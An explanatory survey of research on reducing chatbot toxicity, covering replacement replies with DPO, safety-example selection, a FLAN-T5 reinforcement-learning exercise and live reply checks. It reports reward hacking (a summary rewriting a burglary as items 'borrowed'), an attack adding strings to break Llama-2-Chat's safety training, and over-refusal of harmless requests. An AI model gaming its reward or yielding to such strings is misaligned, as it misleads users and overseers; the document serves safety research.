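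| BlenderBot | 14.0% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Instruct GPT-3 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 2.7% |
| Prost, reply only | 14.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Prost, rule then reply | 38.7% | 4.6% | 19.3% |

The version that wrote a rule first disagreed most often, yet the classifier rated it as offensive as BlenderBot. Kim and colleagues suspect that the classifier mislabeled objections as abuse, since a sentence like "It's not right to think gays are animals" contains the words of the insult it rejects. If so, a developer who chose a chatbot by its offensiveness score would pick Instruct GPT-3, which was neutral in 90% of its replies, and a user could take that neutrality for approval.

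Kim and colleagues warn that training on objections alone could produce a chatbot that is negative about everything, so they recommend mixing in friendlier data. Their rules come mostly from US crowdworkers, many of them white and liberal, and may not suit users elsewhere.

In *Let the Models Respond*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of making chat models less toxic. One was training on DialoCONAN, a set of dialogues that answer hate speech. The other was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for text that a classifier scores highly. They tested two models on 5,549 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. For RedPajama 3B, the figure for toxic completions fell from 0.13 to 0.09 after training on the dialogues and to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. For Falcon 7B, both methods lowered it from 0.10 to 0.08. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but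 they are more likely proportions, since 0.13% of the openings would be only seven.

The two methods lowered the score about equally well, but the dialogues have the advantage of showing the model what to say. After training on them, RedPajama answered an insult about a woman by objecting to the word, while the version trained with reinforcement learning described her as "a complex character".

### Replacing the reply and keeping the context

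Cheruvu and colleagues build such examples from the developer's own data. Their method, Optimus, first uses a classifier to flag toxic pairs of context and reply. It then keeps each flagged context and replaces the reply with a new one, producing what they call healing data. The developer then fine-tunes on the repaired dataset.

Two kinds of replacement reply were tried. The stock reply is always the same and begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." Llama-2-Chat 13B writes the tailored reply, which is empathetic and fits the context. In Maya and Tom's chat, it might replace "You're useless" with "That's annoying, do you want me to wait outside for you?"

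Replacing flagged replies with safe ones should work better than deletion, which left these datasets with almost no safe replies to toxic contexts. After replacement, the model learns from safe replies as well as from the toxic ones that the classifier missed. By the earlier estimates for the offensive data, flagging with Llama-2-Chat would give about 10,300 safe replies and 1,700 missed toxic ones. OpenAI's service would give about 6,600 and 5,400, so the model would learn to reply safely much less strongly.

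Replacement was enough for BART and BlenderBot. In every setting, their response toxicity rates fell below those of the same models trained only on small talk, often to zero. Toxicity was harder to reduce in the Llama-2 chatbot, so Cheruvu and colleagues added another training stage for it.

### Preference training

The extra stage uses direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each training example has a context x, a safe reply and a toxic reply. Here the toxic reply is the one the classifier flagged, and the safe reply is its replacement. Training adjusts the model to increase:

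log σ( β × [ log( p(safe | x) / p₀(safe | x) ) − log( p(toxic | x) / p₀(toxic | x) ) ] )

The model currently gives a reply probability p, and a frozen copy made before this stage gives it probability p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model should make the safe reply more probable than the frozen copy does, and the toxic reply less probable. Lowering the constant β lets the model move further from the copy.

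Suppose the frozen copy gives a safe reply a probability of 0.02 and an insult 0.01. At the start, p equals p₀, so both ratios are 1 and the formula gives log σ(0), or about −0.69. If training doubles the safe reply's probability to 0.04 and cuts the insult's to a quarter of its starting value, 0.0025, the term in square brackets is log 2 − log ¼, or about 2.08. With β at 0.3, the value Cheruvu and colleagues used, the result rises to about −0.43.

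Unlike ordinary fine-tuning on replacement replies, DPO gives the model a signal that the old reply was bad. The researchers hope the model will generalise from the flagged replies to similar ones that the classifier missed.

### Results for the Llama-2 chatbot

The table shows how often chatbots gave toxic responses to toxic contexts. The chatbot trained only on small talk did so 8.8% of the time on the offensive test and 13.1% on the context-dependent test. With the toxic data left in, the rates were 50.8% and 59.6%.

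| Classifier and reply | Offensive: replacement only | Offensive: with DPO | Context-dependent: replacement only | Context-dependent: with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, stock | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-Chat, tailored | 7.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's service, stock | 7.3% | 2.8% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI's service, tailored | 27.5% | 15.4% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective API, stock | 1.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
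| Perspective API, tailored | 14.9% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

With DPO, toxicity stayed above the small-talk rate of 8.8% in only one setting, OpenAI's service with tailored replies on the offensive test. The rate there was 15.4%, still far below the 38.0% that remained after filtering with the same service.

Stock replies mostly led to lower toxicity than tailored ones. A model can easily learn a single stock sentence and reuse it in new contexts, whereas tailored replies differ every time.

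Cheruvu and colleagues also tested DPO without putting replacement replies into the fine-tuning data. (The preference pairs presumably still contained safe replies, since DPO needs them.) On the context-dependent test, the toxicity rate was 30.87%, compared with 44.1% for filtering alone, 7.6% for replacement without DPO, and 3.2% for the full method. Replacement therefore accounted for most of the reduction when the classifier was good. DPO made a larger difference with the two commercial services, which miss more toxic text.

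The chatbot became somewhat worse at predicting harmless conversation. In the offensive experiment, perplexity was 4.27 after training on small talk, 5.31 with the toxic data left in, and between 5.84 and 6.22 with the full method. In the context-dependent experiment, it rose from 5.46 to between 6.00 and 6.27. Coherence, measured with GRADE, hardly changed. It was about 0.60 for the small-talk chatbots and between 0.59 and 0.62 with the full method. Tailored replies did better than stock ones in five of six comparisons.

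A lower β seemed to reduce toxicity further, with slightly higher perplexity. With Perspective and tailored replies, the context-dependent rate was 10.9% at a β of 0.3 and 7.5% at 0.1. But the main results list 7.7% for what appear to be the same settings as the 10.9%, so chance could explain most of the drop from 10.9% to 7.5%.

### What the low rates leave out

The perplexity and coherence scores cover only harmless contexts. For toxic contexts, the study reports whether a reply was toxic, but not its quality. A chatbot that tells a suicidal user "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" could therefore count as a success. Cheruvu and colleagues also gave the tailored replies an advantage by adding some of them to the data for the classifier that graded the chatbots. A bland reply in the same style would probably pass even if the user was in danger.

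The averages also obscure the results for the most worrying class, contexts in which a user is at risk. Even after DPO, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 14% to 21% of these contexts when a commercial service did the flagging. Both services are poor at recognising replies that ignore such a risk, so only a few of those replies had been replaced.

The method tolerates extreme bias in the classifier, as Cheruvu and colleagues claim, but only for some classes of toxic reply. They weakened their classifier until it caught only 15% of one class. The overall toxicity rate stayed near the small-talk level when that class was biased opinions or ignored risks. When it was agreement with toxic statements, the largest class, the rate was 46%, and it was still 28.3% when the classifier caught 45% of that class.

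A false alarm may also do more harm in DPO than in filtering, because DPO trains the model to avoid the harmless reply, while a filter only deletes it. If the classifier mistakes African-American English for abuse, the chatbot could learn to treat the dialect as something to correct. The experiments could not show this because their harmless data was all small talk.

Developers should also read some of the replacement replies, since a model writes them. In one attack, the researchers added strings to the contexts to break Llama-2-Chat's safety training. The model then wrote toxic replacements for 10.5% of the contexts, and the finished chatbot's toxicity rate was 17.3%. Ordinary chat logs won't contain such strings, but a toxic replacement would have the same effect on a smaller scale.

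The whole process took about 4.1 hours on two A100 graphics cards for 22,000 pairs, compared with 1.2 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Writing 2,200 tailored replies took 1.25 of the 4.1 hours, so stock replies are faster as well as slightly safer by this measure. For a chatbot that talks to people in distress, tailored replies still seem worth the extra time.

### Adding safety examples

Replacement replies teach a chatbot how to answer abuse. To keep it refusing harmful requests, a developer can mix in safety examples, which pair such requests with refusals. In *DataRx*, an August follow-up to DataShield, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of examples matters a great deal.

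The study used LoRA to train three models on seven tasks, including arithmetic, medical questions, code and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
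|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, rewritten in the task's format | 20.5% | 17.7% | 72.6% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, rewritten in the task's format | 6.1% | 9.6% | 30.1% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, nearly tripled Llama-3's attack success rate. Some of the dataset's answers are unsafe. For example, one explains how to slip an insect into someone's food, a request Llama-3 would have refused. A developer who adds a safety dataset without reading it can make a model considerably less safe.

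Rewriting the safety examples in the task's format can help the model refuse harmful requests in that format too. If every safety example is a blunt question and every task example is a long customer chat, the model can learn to refuse blunt questions but comply with anything that looks like a chat. A support chatbot might need examples in which a customer makes a harmful request halfway through a conversation about a booking.

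The evidence for format matching is modest. On Aegis, rewriting examples to match the format lowered the attack success rate by 1.4 to 7.6 points compared with random examples. The drop on BeaverTails was far larger, but Llama-2 did the rewriting and may also have cleaned up bad answers. None of the seven tasks was dialogue, so the benefit for chat data is plausible but untested.

DataRx itself leaves the format alone and looks for refusals that the model lacks. It compares a model's activations with the average activations for refusals and for harmful answers:

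refusal score = similarity to refusals − similarity to harmful answers

value of an example = refusal score of the safety answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the safety answer scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, so the example scored 0.24, the difference between the two. The insect example scored −0.27 because its answer was less of a refusal than the model's own.

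Part of DataRx's advantage over random selection comes from considering only examples with refusals. Looking for missing refusals seems to help too, since a rival method that also chose refusals, spread across types of harm, reached 27.9% for Llama-3 with BeaverTails, compared with 13.7% for DataRx. (Elsewhere the paper gives 17.2% for DataRx, which would still be better.) In a cleaner test, Zhang and colleagues gave every example the same refusal sentence. Requests that the model had answered harmfully protected it better than requests it already refused.

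More examples are not always better. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, and larger amounts of Aegis sometimes raised the attack success rate again. The study did not test for toxic replies in conversation. A chatbot that had learned to call Maya useless could keep doing so no matter how much it was trained on refusals.

### Making FLAN-T5's summaries less toxic

Many people first meet these ideas in an exercise from the online course *Generative AI with Large Language Models*. The exercise uses reinforcement learning to make dialogue summaries less toxic, and its results are a warning about small tests. Fernando (2023) published the code with its output in *Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT*.

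The exercise starts with FLAN-T5, a model with about 250 million parameters that has already learned to summarise DialogSum conversations. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a summary for each of 16 conversations.
2. The Dynabench hate speech classifier scores each conversation together with its summary. Its logit for "not hate" is the reward.
3. A program adjusts the model's LoRA weights to make summaries with high rewards more probable, using a method called proximal policy optimization, or PPO.

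A model trained only for reward could drift into writing cheerful nonsense, so PPO subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

adjusted reward = r − β × [ log p(summary | dialogue) − log p₀(summary | dialogue) ]

The reward used in training is r − β log(p/p₀), where r is the classifier's reward, p is the probability of a summary under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under a frozen copy. Suppose r is 3, β is 0.2 and training has made a summary 100 times as probable. The penalty is 0.2 × log 100, or about 0.92, which leaves a reward of about 2.08. Averaged over the summaries the model generates, log(p/p₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

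The reward is flawed because it encourages a summariser to leave out rude things that people said. In the exercise's example, a summary reporting that someone didn't like a film earns 3.11, while one reporting that they called it "terrible, dumb and stupid" earns −0.69, even though the second contains no hate speech and could be accurate.

After ten steps, or 160 summaries, the exercise compares average toxicity scores before and after training. In the thread *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, a learner named Chris saw the average rise from 0.027 to 0.044, and another learner had a similar result. But the average fell in a run in the forum thread *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification*.

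| Run | Before | After | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris | 0.027 | 0.044 | −64% |
| Another learner in the same thread | 0.018 | 0.029 | −56% |
| Fernando | 0.030 | 0.043 | −46% |
| *Week3-Lab3-Detoxification* | 0.042 | 0.018 | 57% |

The percentages look large because the starting scores were so low that even a tiny change is a large fraction of them. The averages are all close to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5. DialogSum consists of polite conversations from language exercises, so there was almost no toxicity to remove.

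The averages are also too noisy to show whether the training worked. Each covers only 11 summaries, which the model writes partly at random, so Chris's whole increase could come from a single summary whose score rose by 0.19. The standard error of the change is about 0.021, larger than the change itself. The starting scores range from 0.018 to 0.042, although the learners should all have begun with the same model.

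The code may also contain a mistake. A learner points out in the thread *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop* that the classifier lists its more probable label first, and the program always takes the first score as the reward. For a hateful summary, that is the score for "hate", so the program rewards the model for being hateful. This would seldom happen with such polite data, but on an abusive chat log it could defeat the purpose of the training.

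Several learners suspected reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Reading the summaries is the way to check for it. In one of Fernando's conversations, a couple come home to a break-in. The summary from before training mentioned the break-in. The summary from after training earned a higher reward, but it said the couple opened the window themselves and found that the television and stereo had been "borrowed". In the thread *Practical usefulness of RLHF in lab #3?*, the summary with the largest gain said that Alice didn't want to visit someone, when she had cancelled because her mother was ill.

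A reward for pleasant text might lead the model to change a burglary into borrowing. But the model also made many mistakes before training, and the reward fell for 12 of Fernando's 20 summaries, so ordinary errors explain the change equally well. The exercise is only an illustration. Scalena and colleagues used the same classifier as a reward on models that did write toxic text, and toxicity fell.

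### Checking replies before users see them

A developer can also check each reply before sending it. The simplest check blocks a toxic reply and sends a stock message instead. Kim and colleagues object that this interrupts the conversation and can shut down harmless discussions of race or gender. A less disruptive method has the chatbot write several replies and sends the best one. Adolphs and colleagues compared this with their own method. Choosing the best of several replies raised the share of safe replies from 59.4% to only 74.6%, probably because it doesn't help when all the candidates are bad.

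Another option is to guide the chatbot instead of blocking it. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model, Canary, to detect whether a conversation needs caution and to supply a relevant social rule. It also has a label for emergencies, where the chatbot should hand the conversation to a person. Human judges preferred GPT-3's replies two to three times as often when GPT-3 was given the rule. A developer can update a model like Canary without retraining the chatbot. However, Canary assigned the right safety label only 77% of the time.

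A live check misses whatever its classifier misses, so one that uses Perspective would still miss most replies that ignore a risk to the user. The check also doesn't change the model itself, so toxic replies return as soon as someone runs the model without the check.
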